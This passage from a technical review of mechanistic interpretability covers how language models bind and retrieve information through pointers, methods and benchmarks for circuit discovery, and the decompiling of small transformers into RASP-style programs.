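| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Normal answer | Tea | Pie |

They ran the model on the counterfactual text and copied the activations at its last token into the run on the original text, at the last layer before the model fetches its answer. Each possible result gives a different answer. A positional pointer from the counterfactual means "clause 2", so the model would answer "jam", which is in clause 2 of the original. A lexical pointer means "whatever goes with Ann", so the model would answer "ale", which goes with Ann in the original. A reflexive pointer means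 "the token pie", which is in clause 3 of the original, so the model would answer "pie". If the patch had no effect, the answer would still be "tea".

On lists of 20 groups, the small model Gemma-2-2B followed the positional prediction almost exclusively when the pointer referred to the first or last group. In the middle of the list, only about 20% of its answers matched that prediction. Many of the others followed the lexical or reflexive prediction. The rest matched none of the three but clustered around the group that the positional pointer indicated, so position still influenced them, though imprecisely. This would fit Feng and Steinhardt's finding that the model confuses tags that are close together, although neither paper tests the connection.

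The model's use of the lexical and reflexive mechanisms depended on which of the three items in a group the question asked for. In these lists, it relied on the reflexive mechanism for the first item, both mechanisms for the middle item, and mainly the lexical mechanism for the last. One would expect this pattern from the left-to-right limit.

The swap in the table can't distinguish a reflexive pointer from the answer itself, because patching in the word "pie" would produce the same result as patching in a pointer to its token. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore changed the counterfactual so that its answer was "cod", a word missing from the original text. Patching at the usual layer no longer made the model give the counterfactual answer, as one would expect if the patch contained a pointer with nothing to point to. Patching one layer later did make the model answer "cod", because the model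 had retrieved the word by then. This second result rules out the possibility that the model simply never gives answers missing from its text.

### Combining the three mechanisms

Gur-Arieh and colleagues then tried to predict the model's output from the three pointers together. Let P, L and R be the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive pointers indicate. The score for group i is

Y(i) = w · N(i; P, σ(P)²) + u(L) · [i = L] + v(R) · [i = R]

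Each square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it is true and 0 otherwise. N is a bell curve centred on P, and its width σ is greater when P is in the middle of the list. The weights w, u and v set the strength of each mechanism, and u and v can differ between groups. A softmax turns the scores into a predicted probability for each answer.

With 20 groups, the pointers can take 8,000 combinations of values. The researchers made 150 interventions for each combination, averaged the resulting probabilities, and fitted the formula to 70% of these averages. They measured the formula's fit on held-out data with a similarity score that equals 1 when two sets of probabilities are identical. The results below are for Gemma-2-2B on a single task.

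| Formula | Question about first item | Middle item | Last item |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without the lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Without the positional term | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal chance for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The full formula's average of 0.95 is the "95% agreement" in the paper's abstract. It measures how closely two averaged sets of probabilities match, so it doesn't mean the formula predicts 95% of individual answers. The exact-position account does worse than giving every group an equal chance because it assigns all the probability to a single group, which is often the wrong one. Replacing the bell curve in the full formula with an exact position lowers the average score to 0.85, so the blur is an important part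 of the account.

The researchers found the same general mixture of mechanisms in nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They tested all nine models on two tasks, but only two of the models on all ten. The evidence across models therefore comes mostly from different experiments than the evidence across tasks.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also inserted sentences with no names or objects to remember between the groups. The mixture stayed much the same at first, even when the text was ten times as long. With about 10,000 tokens of filler, the lexical mechanism had weakened and the positional signal had almost disappeared for most of the first half of the list. They suggest this may explain why language models tend to miss information in the middle of long texts.

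### Why short lists hid the difference

The swap can separate the three mechanisms only if there are at least four groups, so that each mechanism gives a different answer and a fourth answer is left for the case where the patch does nothing. With two groups, only one answer differs from the normal one, so all three mechanisms would have to give it.

Using new words in the counterfactual text, as Prakash and colleagues did, partly solves this problem. In their test, a lexical pointer to Carla would have left the answer at coffee, so the change to beer is evidence for the positional mechanism. But in a list of two, every pair is either first or last, where the positional mechanism dominates, so an account based only on position and an account that mixes three mechanisms predict nearly the same results. Their questions also always asked for the last item in a group, which left little role for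 the reflexive mechanism.

The earlier results still hold for short texts, but a model that uses one mechanism on two pairs doesn't necessarily use it everywhere. A test should use a list long enough for each candidate mechanism to predict a different answer, vary which group and which item the question concerns, and count the answers that no candidate predicts. In the 20-group experiment, those unexplained answers revealed the blur.

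### Finding the match inside the attention heads

Patching the final token shows that a pointer is there, but not how attention heads match it to an address. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, looked for the match in the heads' queries and keys. Their prompts list nine objects in nine labelled boxes, then ask which box holds one of them. Let q be a head's query at the end of the question and k its key at a box's label. To find the part of the match that depends on order, they compute

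ΔC = average of q kᵀ when the box's place matches the object's − average of q kᵀ when it does not

Whatever contributes equally in both cases cancels out. A standard matrix decomposition of ΔC then gives the directions in the queries and keys that are used for the match. A similar comparison, between prompts that ask about different objects, gives the directions for the lexical match.

Llama-3.1-8B had nine heads that attended to the correct box often enough to study. In these heads, order usually took up two or three dimensions and lexical identity nine or ten. Lee and colleagues swapped the key components of the correct box and another box within these dimensions. Swapping either set moved some of the head's attention to the other box, swapping both moved most of it, and swapping random dimensions did almost nothing. This supports two of Gur-Arieh and colleagues' three mechanisms using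 a different method, but Lee and colleagues measured where the head attends rather than what the model answers.

Attention scores are linear in the query, so Lee and colleagues can also split each score into a part due to order, a part due to lexical identity and a remainder. In their example, order and lexical identity do not account for the whole score. The method can find only matches that the researcher has thought to define, so it would not show what the remainder consists of.

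Pointers can also refer to parts of an image. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) studies a model that takes both images and text, and finds 32 attention heads that use a pointer at the end of the prompt to read a letter from one panel of an image. Replacing these heads' queries redirected the model to a different panel in 74.0% of cases, while replacing those of 32 random heads from the same layers never did. When a new pointer was patched in but these heads kept their original queries, the model gave its original answer in 98.4% of cases, so nearly all of the pointer's effect passes through these heads.

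### Stored bindings that retrieval does not use

A model can store a binding in a place that its retrieval mechanism does not read from. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight characters, each with one trait, and trained a probe to read the traits from the full stops in the text. At each full stop, the probe could read the current character's trait almost perfectly and the previous character's with high accuracy. It used nearly unrelated directions for the two, so the model has something like separate slots for the current and previous characters.

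The model used the slots for different purposes. To answer which character is tall, it used only the current-character slot, on the tokens describing the tall character. The previous-character slot held the same fact on the next character's tokens, but the model did not use that copy to answer such questions. It used the previous-character slot to determine who came after whom and to detect whether neighbouring characters had conflicting traits.

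This suggests that retrieval should fail when the model has to store two bindings at one token, as in "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food", where "food" belongs to both people. Bogdan and Lindsey found that open-weight models performed near chance on questions about such sentences, but the newer Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro could answer them. These newer models may bind in a more elaborate way, in which case an account based on Qwen3-32B would need changes to apply to them.

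### Following a chain of references

All of these models learned from general text, and the researchers studied them after training. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) instead trained a transformer on a single task, which let them watch the mechanism form. The model had 12 layers and 37.8 million parameters. Each input was a 17-line program. Every line but the last set a variable equal to a digit or to an earlier variable, and the last line asked for the value of one variable.

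For example, a program might contain the lines b = 8, q = b and z = q, then ask for z. The model has to go from z to q, q to b, and b to 8, which Wu and colleagues count as three hops. The programs needed one to four hops and also contained chains that did not affect the answer, some of which branched off from the correct one.

Training went through three phases. For the first 800 steps, the model learned only that the answer was a digit, and its accuracy was about 12%. Accuracy then jumped to 56% as the model began giving the digit on the first line of the program, or sometimes the one on the second. This shortcut worked well because long chains tended to start near the top. After about 14,000 steps, accuracy began to rise steeply again, and by the end of training it exceeded 99.9% on new programs for every number of hops.

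To find the final mechanism, Wu and colleagues changed the digit at the start of the chain and patched activations from the changed program into the original run. A patch that made the model give the new digit showed that the digit's value was passing through that location. In programs where the shortcut would fail, the value moved along the chain through the later layers. In the example, it would go from the line b = 8 to q = b, then to z = q, and finally to the end of the question. One or two heads in layers 6 and 7 were mainly responsible for the first hop, and three heads in layers 7 to 9 handled the next two. One of the three handled both of these later hops, which suggests that the model represents the references in a similar way at different stages of the chain.

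Wu and colleagues also found that the activations at the right-hand side of each line in the chain have one set of directions for the digit (the payload) and another for the name of the variable on the left (the address). The token 8 in b = 8 would therefore hold both the value 8 and the name b, so a later line could use the name to find the value. Swapping only the digit directions between programs changed the answer as predicted in 92% of cases, and swapping only the name directions did so in 87%.

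The model kept its first shortcut after it learned to follow chains. When the answer was on the first line, the digit usually still went directly to the end of the program in the earliest layers. The chain mechanism overrode this shortcut only when the answer was elsewhere. An experimenter who tested only programs with the answer on the first line would find the shortcut and could easily miss the pointers. The account is also incomplete for the longest chains. In at least some four-hop programs, the patching signal disappeared after the second line of the chain, even though the model answered almost all four-hop programs correctly.

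## Finding the circuit that does the work

Wu and colleagues identified a few attention heads that move a digit along a chain of references, but these heads are only part of the mechanism. A circuit is the subset of components responsible for a behaviour, and it should include everything the network needs for the task and as little else as possible.

### The procedure

Researchers treat the network as a graph. In a transformer, the nodes are usually attention heads and MLPs. An edge joins two nodes when the later one can read what the earlier one added to the residual stream. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) counts 80,581 edges in Pythia-410M, a fairly small language model. A search for a circuit has five steps.

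1. Choose a behaviour, and pair each input with a contrasting input that calls for a different answer.
2. Choose the unit to keep or discard, such as a head, an edge or a learned feature.
3. Score each unit by swapping its activations between the two runs.
4. Discard the units that matter least.
5. Test the remainder by replacing everything outside it with activations from the contrasting input.

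Swaps can go in two directions. Noising puts an activation from the contrasting run into the normal run to see whether the model loses the correct answer. Denoising puts an activation from the normal run into the contrasting run to see whether the correct answer returns. Each direction can miss a component that the other finds. If two heads can each do the job alone, noising one of them changes nothing, but denoising one restores the answer. If the job needs both heads, denoising only one doesn't restore the answer, but noising either one is enough to lose it.

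The usual score for the finished circuit is its faithfulness, which has the same form as the normalised logit difference used in patching:

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(network) − m(empty))

Here m is the logit difference, and "empty" means that every unit has its contrasting activation. A score of 1 means that the logit difference in favor of the right answer is the same for the circuit as for the whole network.

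### Two heads that continue a pattern

The induction circuit continues the sequence A B … A with B. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described it in small transformers in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, and Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) looked for it in larger ones in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*.

It needs two heads in different layers. At the position of B, a previous-token head attends one place back and copies information about A. If e(A) is the vector for A and M is the head's copying map, that position now holds e(B) + M e(A), which amounts to "B, and the token before me was A". At the second A, an induction head in a later layer forms a query from e(A) and compares it with the keys at earlier positions. With Q and K as its query and key matrices, the part of the score that matters is

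(Q e(A))ᵀ K M e(A)

Training makes the induction head's attention score large when the final token matches the token recorded at the earlier position. The head therefore attends to B and copies it forward, which raises the logit of B. In pointer terms, the final A is the pointer, the copy of A at B's position is the address, and B is the payload. A single layer of heads can't do this by matching content, because B's key would not yet contain any information about A.

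One could find both heads by noising, using X B … A as the contrast to A B … A. In the contrasting run, the previous-token head records X at B, where it would normally record A. Putting that record into the normal run removes the match and its effect on the induction head. With A B … X as the contrast, the record at B would be the same in both runs, because B can't receive information from later tokens. Swapping it would change nothing, so the search would miss the previous-token head.

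The contrasting input can also change the task. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that must choose between two names in a sentence. If the contrasting input replaces one of them with a random name, the test measures only whether the model prefers the right name to a random one.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known circuit in a general language model, found in GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the model should answer "Mary", the indirect object. Some attention heads detect that John has appeared twice. Others use this to steer "name mover" heads away from John, and the name movers copy the remaining name to the output. Finding the circuit's 26 heads took a long series of experiments by hand.

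### Four ways to search

Wang and colleagues used path patching, in which the researcher swaps only what one component passes to another. They worked backwards from the output, first finding the heads that affected the answer, then the earlier heads that affected those. The researcher interprets each part along the way but can miss parts they didn't test for.

ACDC, which Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues introduced in 2023, automates the pruning. It starts with the whole graph and noises one edge at a time. If the output distribution stays within a chosen threshold of the original, ACDC removes the edge. Each removal changes the network on which the next edge is tested, so the final circuit depends on the order of testing. It also depends on the threshold. In Bayat Makou and colleagues' experiments, moving the threshold by one step changed the size of the circuit by a factor of two or three.

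Attribution patching avoids running the network once for every edge. It estimates the effect of a swap as

effect ≈ (contrasting activation − normal activation) · gradient of m

where the gradient says how m responds to a tiny change in the activation. One backward pass gives the gradients for all edges. The estimate fails where a tiny change and a complete swap have very different effects. A head that puts 99.9% of its attention on one position, for example, may hardly respond to a small nudge, though a full swap would redirect it. The variant EAP-IG therefore averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs, and *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit discovery, recommends it as the default.

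Learned masks give every unit an adjustable weight and use training to find which units to keep. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) draws a different circuit size at random for each training step, so one run ranks all the units. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) trains its method to find sets of heads whose removal does the most damage. The method took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 97 minutes for patching each head exactly. On smaller models it was two to eight times slower than exact patching.

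| Method | Cost | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Manual path patching | One experiment per path, and much human time | Parts that nobody thought to test |
| ACDC | At least one run per edge | Order of removal and choice of threshold |
| Attribution (EAP, EAP-IG) | A few passes for all edges together | Approximate effects, with each edge scored separately |
| Learned masks | Many training steps, whatever the number of units | Training settings and the choice of what to optimise |

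### Standings on a shared benchmark

Mueller and colleagues built MIB to compare circuit-finding methods on the same tasks and models. They measure faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the network to all of it, and summarise the curve with two scores. CPR is the area under the curve, so a higher score means better performance on the task. CMD is the area between the curve and 1, so a score of 0 means the circuits match the network at every size.

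In baseline tests by Mueller and colleagues, EAP-IG did best on average. On the indirect-object task, its CMD was between 0.01 and 0.04 in four models, against about 0.7 for random circuits. Exact edge patching scored 0.02 on GPT-2 but 0.49 on Qwen-2.5. They suggest that they ran it on too few examples because it is slow, and that even exact scores for single edges may not predict what happens when many edges are patched at once.

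Later entries improved on these results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that averaging the scores of several methods gave the strongest CPR. Another team did especially well on CMD by discarding edges whose effect changed sign between samples of the data. In September 2026, Arora and colleagues reported first place on the leaderboard, with an average CPR of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up.

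A circuit that behaved exactly like the network at every size would have a CPR of about 1, so these circuits, which score 5.6, must on average prefer the right answer several times more strongly than the network does. Pruning can produce this by removing components that favor the other answer. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that CPR rewards such overshoot and that large circuits dominate the score. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the released circuits on twelve combinations of model and task and found an average CMD of about 0.92, compared with 0.24 for their own circuits. The released circuits, which led on CPR, did worse on CMD than random circuits had in the original baselines, though the two tests used different units.

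The ranking also depends on the task. The learned mask in *IBCircuit* (2026) recovered the published indirect-object circuit better than ACDC did, but trailed ACDC on a number-comparison task. MIB's baselines do not include ACDC. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared it with EAP-IG on a copying task, using circuits of equal size. In models above 70M parameters, ACDC's circuits kept 79–99% of the model's accuracy, while EAP-IG's kept 2–15%. They attribute the difference to picking the highest-scoring edges one by one, which can leave disconnected pieces.

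### Features and sparse weights

A circuit made of whole attention heads and MLPs can be accurate but hard to read, because one component often takes part in many unrelated computations. Two 2025 projects tried to get smaller, more meaningful parts. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues for using single neurons instead.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, introduced attribution graphs in *Circuit Tracing*. They train a replacement for the model's MLPs that builds each output from a few features in a very large set. For a single prompt, they hold the attention patterns fixed so that the features' direct effects on each other are linear. They then draw a graph of the features that contributed most to the answer, with extra nodes for what the replacement failed to reproduce.

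Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. When the model adds 36 and 59, one path estimates the sum at around 92. Another uses features that act like entries in an addition table to determine that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Combining the two results gives 95. When asked how it did the sum, the model describes carrying the 1, but the graph does not show that step. The researchers also checked parts of their graphs by changing features in the original model. However, each graph covers only one prompt. Because the attention patterns are fixed, it also does not explain why a head attends to a particular position, which is half the mechanism of a program built on pointers.

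In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code while forcing nearly all the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then pruned the models to find the circuits for simple tasks. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models with a similar training loss.

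In one task the model must predict whether a list ends with one closing bracket or two. Part of the circuit detects opening brackets. An attention head then averages this signal over the text so far, and a later head in effect compares the average with a threshold to determine whether the list is nested. The average depends on the length of the text as well as the number of brackets, so two brackets in 10 tokens give 0.2, but two in 40 tokens give only 0.05. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would make mistakes on long lists, and it did. This description is much closer to a program than a list of heads is, but the model was trained to be readable, and such models take far more compute to train than ordinary ones of the same ability.

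*MINAR* (2026) applies circuit discovery to graph neural networks rather than language models. These networks pass messages along the edges of a graph, and the paper trains them on classical algorithms before searching for circuits.

### Backups, replacements and averages

GPT-2 small has backup name mover heads, which do little until an experimenter disables the main ones and then take over much of their work. Noising the main heads alone therefore makes them look unimportant. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured an effect of 0.14 for the main heads and 0.74 for the backups. When they held downstream components at their normal activations to prevent them from compensating, the effect was 1.16 for the main heads and 0.60 for the backups.

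That correction helps explain this circuit, but it did not generally produce better circuits. In the researchers' wider tests, holding all the downstream heads fixed lowered every score on GPT-2 and Llama. With one group of settings per model, their full method scored 0.65 for the damage done by removing its circuits, barely above the 0.64 for exact patching of single heads.

Removing a circuit can also harm tasks other than the intended one, because a search can find heads that nearly every task depends on. Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed each circuit and measured how much the model's performance on other tasks dropped. On Qwen3-1.7B, the heads that EAP-IG picked were as important as those picked by any other method on four of five tasks. But on three of the five, removing them harmed the other tasks more than the intended one.

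Results also depend on what replaces the discarded activations, which can be zeros, an average over many inputs, or activations from a contrasting input. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2, Mueller and colleagues got a CMD of 0.29 when they searched for circuits using averages and 0.03 when they used contrasting inputs. They scored every circuit with contrasting inputs, which favours circuits found the same way, so the gap doesn't show that averages are wrong. But because the choice can affect the result this much, a faithfulness score means little unless the replacement is stated.

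Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) examined such choices in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* and warned that an average can hide failures on individual inputs. Suppose a circuit recovers 180% of the logit difference on half the prompts and 20% on the rest. Its average is 100%, but it doesn't match the network on any prompt. Bayat Makou and colleagues recount that later researchers found failures of this kind in the indirect-object circuit, which systematically goes wrong on some harmless inputs.

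### Seventy-five circuits for one task

A search usually returns one circuit, and researchers often call it *the* circuit for the task. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether finding a different circuit in another search implies that the network has a second mechanism.

The task was to copy a word. Each prompt has five words, a target, ten other words, and the first five again, after which the model should produce the target. The researchers varied only how common the words were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a control that mixed them in their natural proportions. For each of five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, they ran ACDC three times in each of the five conditions, with fresh words every time. This gave 75 circuits.

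The circuits looked specialised when compared by their edges alone, which might suggest that a model handles rare and common words by different routes. The researchers measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges in either circuit. In the largest model, overlap averaged 0.385 for circuits from the same frequency band and 0.366 for circuits from different bands. The gap was small but statistically reliable in all five models. In the four larger models, circuits for rarer words also tended to be bigger.

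To test this, the researchers took the edges common to all five conditions (the "universal core") and added edges from one band's circuit. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 0.756 on that band and by 0.733 on the others, while adding the same number of random edges raised it by only 0.010. Edges that seemed to belong to one band therefore helped every band almost equally. The paper describes the added edges as ones found in a single condition, but their gain equals the entire gap between the core and the full circuit, and a separate breakdown attributes almost none of that gap to such edges. The added set probably included everything in the band's circuit outside the core, but the conclusion that the bands share this work holds either way.

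The universal core was not enough by itself, with only about 14% of the full circuit's accuracy in the largest model. A looser core of edges found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70M. The smallest model's figure was unstable because that model succeeded at the task only 30% to 67% of the time. The shared edges disproportionately involved previous-token heads and, in every model above 70M, heads with the attention pattern of an induction head.

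Repeated searches on the same band varied almost as much. In the largest model, only 21–27% of the edges turned up in all three runs. Yet across the five models, each circuit worked on average about as well on the words from another run as on its own. Each model seems to contain several routes that would work, and small differences in the words seem to determine which one ACDC keeps. Researchers who listed every possible circuit in toy networks also found many that worked perfectly, as a later section describes.

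The researchers also swapped activations between prompts from different bands. In the models above 70M, the output followed the source prompt at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two prompts came from the same band. The swaps worked best late in the network, at the last token, where the activations may already hold the target word. This is good evidence that the bands share a format for the answer, but weaker evidence that the model computes the answer the same way in each band.

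Part of the confusion comes from how researchers score circuits. Many keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, including connections that the search rejected, which can make an incomplete circuit look almost perfect. The universal core of the largest model had an accuracy of about 97% when scored this way, but only about 12% with just the selected connections.

To check that their search could find different mechanisms if they existed, Bayat Makou and colleagues built a case in which they did. They trained ten small transformers on prompts that began with one of two cues. One cue meant the model should copy a word from the prompt, and the other meant it should use a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, disabling the later attention heads damaged only the copying, and disabling the later MLPs damaged only the memorised answers. When the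 researchers ran their usual search on those six, circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.789, and circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.211. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. So the method can detect separate mechanisms, at least when they are this distinct.

A smaller study of subject–verb agreement showed the same split between structure and function, although circuits for rare words were no longer consistently larger. Both studies used Pythia models. ACDC also kept or removed each edge at all text positions at once, so the test could not detect whether two bands used the same edge at different positions.

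### Heads that look like grammar

It is a mistake to assume that a head's attention pattern shows its function. Earlier researchers had found four heads in GPT-2 small that attend from a verb to its subject. In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) asked whether the model relies on these heads.

They used 48 sentences such as "The flower by the bed is", where "blooming" would fit the flower and "made" would fit the bed. At the verb, they forced all four heads to attend only to the bed. They scored the model's preference on a scale where 1 means it continues as if the flower were the only noun, and 0 as if the bed were. The average fell from 0.94 to 0.72, so the model still treated the flower as the subject.

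They also compared the four heads with random sets of four others. On the chosen pairs of words, the random sets had a larger effect in 12.3% of simulations, so the syntax heads did not clearly stand out. Over the model's whole distribution of next words, random sets had a larger effect in only 3.5%, below the researchers' 5% threshold. The heads probably influence the prediction, but information about the subject must also reach it in other ways. The test covered one small model and one type of sentence, and some of the other routes may be backups like those in the indirect-object circuit.

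### From a circuit to an algorithm

Finding a circuit shows where a computation happens, but describing the algorithm also requires knowing what each part holds and how that changes. For example, a circuit search on the transformer that counts to find parity would return the same attention head and MLP whether the MLP had learned a general rule or had only memorised the totals common in training.

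The evidence for a circuit also often comes from one kind of prompt. Every copying prompt in Bayat Makou and colleagues' main study had 21 tokens, so their circuits are little evidence of what the models do with 200 tokens. They also cite work on the indirect-object task where the same head kept its general role but carried different signals when the prompt's wording changed. Circuit size may also differ between training runs (discussed in a later section).

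To turn a circuit into an algorithm, a researcher has to say what information passes along each edge and predict how changing that information will affect the output, including on inputs of other lengths. Gao and colleagues did part of this when they used their account of the bracket circuit to predict the failure on long lists. Prakash and colleagues did another part when they patched in a reference to the first drink and the model answered "beer".

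## Turning a whole transformer into a readable program

A circuit for copying has to connect the answer to every position where the copied word might appear, so it depends on the length of the text. A program can cover all of these positions with one instruction, such as "find where the current word occurred before and read the word after it". Writing such instructions requires a language whose operations match what attention heads and MLPs can do. Researchers can then translate programs into weights or, with much more difficulty, weights into programs. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for translating weights into programs for small transformers trained in the ordinary way.

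### A language with three operations

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced the language RASP in *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021), four years after they adapted L* to recurrent networks. A RASP variable holds one value for each input position, and programs combine variables using three kinds of operation.

- Select compares a key at each position with a query at each position, and returns a table showing which positions read from which.
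- Aggregate takes the values at the selected positions and averages them.
- A per-position operation applies the same function to the value at every position separately.

Select and aggregate together roughly correspond to an attention head, and per-position operations correspond to an MLP. For example, suppose the input is "hey" and each position selects all the earlier ones. If the values are 1, 2 and 3, aggregate averages the selected values, giving 0 at h, which has no earlier positions, 1 at e, and 1.5 at y.

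Because aggregate can only average, a program has to find counts indirectly. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) explains how a program finds the length of its input. The program marks the first position with 1 and the others with 0, then averages over all positions. With five symbols the average is 0.2, and a per-position operation computes 1/0.2 = 5. A program that reverses a string needs the length before it can compute which position to read from, so it takes two rounds of attention.

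A three-line program finds the most frequent letter in a string. It represents each letter as a one-hot vector, a list of numbers with 1 in that letter's position and 0 everywhere else. Averaging these vectors gives each letter's share of the string.

1. shares = aggregate(every position so far, token)
2. scores = the shares of the letters, ignoring any markers
3. answer = the letter with the highest score

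In an example from Huang and colleagues, the input is o, b, r, o between a start marker and a separator. At the separator, o has a share of 2/6 and each of the other symbols has 1/6, so the answer is o. The first line uses the same uniform averaging as the counting program for parity.

### Compiled and constrained transformers

In *Tracr*, Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) wrote a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. Researchers already know the program each compiled network runs, so they can check whether an interpretability method finds it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) lists two collections for this purpose, one with 121 RASP programs written by GPT-4 and one with 86 programs and their compiled transformers.

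Several groups have recovered programs from compiled networks, but these networks were built to mirror a program, so success on them doesn't guarantee success on trained ones. Compiled heads use only hard attention, which selects positions outright instead of spreading graded weights over them, and compiled networks often have more layers than the program needs.

Another approach is to constrain a transformer during training so that it stays readable. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) trained modified transformers that a fixed procedure converts into discrete programs. Each head's output has its own place in the residual stream, which keeps the variables separate. The method found effective solutions to several artificial and real-world tasks, but it could have trouble with longer inputs and with finding concise programs. For harder tasks, Friedman and colleagues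 describe the program as a collection of readable functions rather than a single algorithm. *Weights to Code* (2026) extracts programs from a later design of this type, the Discrete Transformer.

Neither approach tells us what an ordinary transformer learns. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, 2023) conjectured that transformers tend to generalise to longer inputs on tasks that a short RASP program can solve, which suggests that they may learn such programs. But the conjecture is only about whether a program exists, and a network could generalise without running it. Huang and colleagues wanted to find out whether trained networks run these programs.

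### Rewriting the weights as a program

The target language, D-RASP (for "decompiled RASP"), follows attention more closely than RASP does. A selector gives each pair of positions a score instead of a yes or no, and the aggregate operation turns the scores into weights with a softmax. Programs start from two one-hot variables, token and pos, which record the symbol and the position. The project operation converts a variable into scores for the next token.

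The translation has to deal with a step that the earlier description of a transformer left out. Before a component reads from the residual stream, a layer norm subtracts the mean of the vector and divides by its spread. The spread depends on the entire vector, so the effect of each contribution depends on all the others. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that they can replace the division with multiplication by a constant:

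(x − mean) / √(variance + ε) · γ + β  becomes  (x − mean) · γ′ + β

They call this the linear layer norm assumption. To support it, they cite a 2025 study by Baroni and colleagues in which language models fine-tuned to work without the division lost little performance.

Under this assumption, the sums in the residual stream can be taken apart exactly. At the start, each position holds E·token + P·pos, where E and P contain the learned vectors for symbols and positions. An attention score multiplies two such sums, so it splits into four terms. The term that compares tokens is

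token(i)ᵀ (Eᵀ Qᵀ K E) token(s)

where i is the position doing the reading, s is the position it reads from, and Q and K are the head's query and key matrices. The matrix in brackets is a table with one row and one column for each symbol. It shows how strongly the head, when at one symbol, attends to another. The network may carry 256 numbers at every position, but none of those dimensions appears in the table.

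The head's output also splits into an average of the token vectors and an average of the position vectors. Each average becomes a new variable, and later layers build more variables from these. Every variable therefore stands for one path through the network, such as "token, averaged by head 2 in layer 1, then by head 1 in layer 3". Huang and colleagues prove that the resulting program gives the same outputs as the transformer if the layer norm assumption holds exactly.

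This program is usually far too long to read. A model with four layers and four heads per layer starts with two variables. Each head in the first layer adds an average of each variable, which brings the total to ten. Splitting the MLP into separate functions of each variable, as the method later tries to do, doubles that to twenty. Each further layer multiplies the number by ten, so the last layer begins with 2,000 variables. Each of its four heads needs a selector for every pairing of a query variable with a key variable, so the layer needs 16 million in all. The whole program has 16,201,616 lines.

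### Cutting the program down

Huang and colleagues never write out the long program. They first prune connections between whole components, as in a circuit search, then expand what remains into paths and prune those, and finally prune the individual selectors. The pruning uses learned masks, and masking a connection replaces its signal with a learned constant, which is the same at every position in the text. Training adjusts the masks and constants together to minimise

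difference from the network's outputs + λ × expected number of connections

A larger λ gives a shorter program that usually matches the network less well, so the researchers try many values. The same training finds the constants for the layer norms.

The full program for a network with one layer and one head has 13 lines: four selectors, two averages, an MLP, five contributions to the scores, and a final prediction. On the most-frequent-letter task, pruning leaves the average of the tokens, its contribution to the scores, and the prediction. Removing all the selectors makes the attention uniform, which is what the task needs.

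In the last step, the researchers try to replace the remaining tables and functions with simple ones from a library. A table might become "key equals query" or "key is one place before query", and an MLP might become a function that keeps only the largest entry. They accept a replacement if the program still matches the network closely enough. When nothing in the library fits, they push the entries of a table towards zeros and whole numbers, and interpret an MLP by looking at sample inputs and outputs. In the published programs, library entries replaced 34% of the selectors, 30% of the projections and 19% of the MLP operations, so a person still has to work out what the rest do.

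### The copying program

One task was to copy a list of numbers with no repeats. Given 14, 23, 6, 9 and a separator, the transformer should write 14, 23, 6, 9 and an end marker. The core of the extracted program has four lines.

1. s1 = select(the position one place before this one)
2. previous = aggregate(s1, token)
3. s2 = select(positions where "previous" equals the current token)
4. next = aggregate(s2, token)

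The first two lines record at each position which token came before it.

| Token | 14 | 23 | 6 | 9 | separator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous | start marker | 14 | 23 | 6 | 9 |

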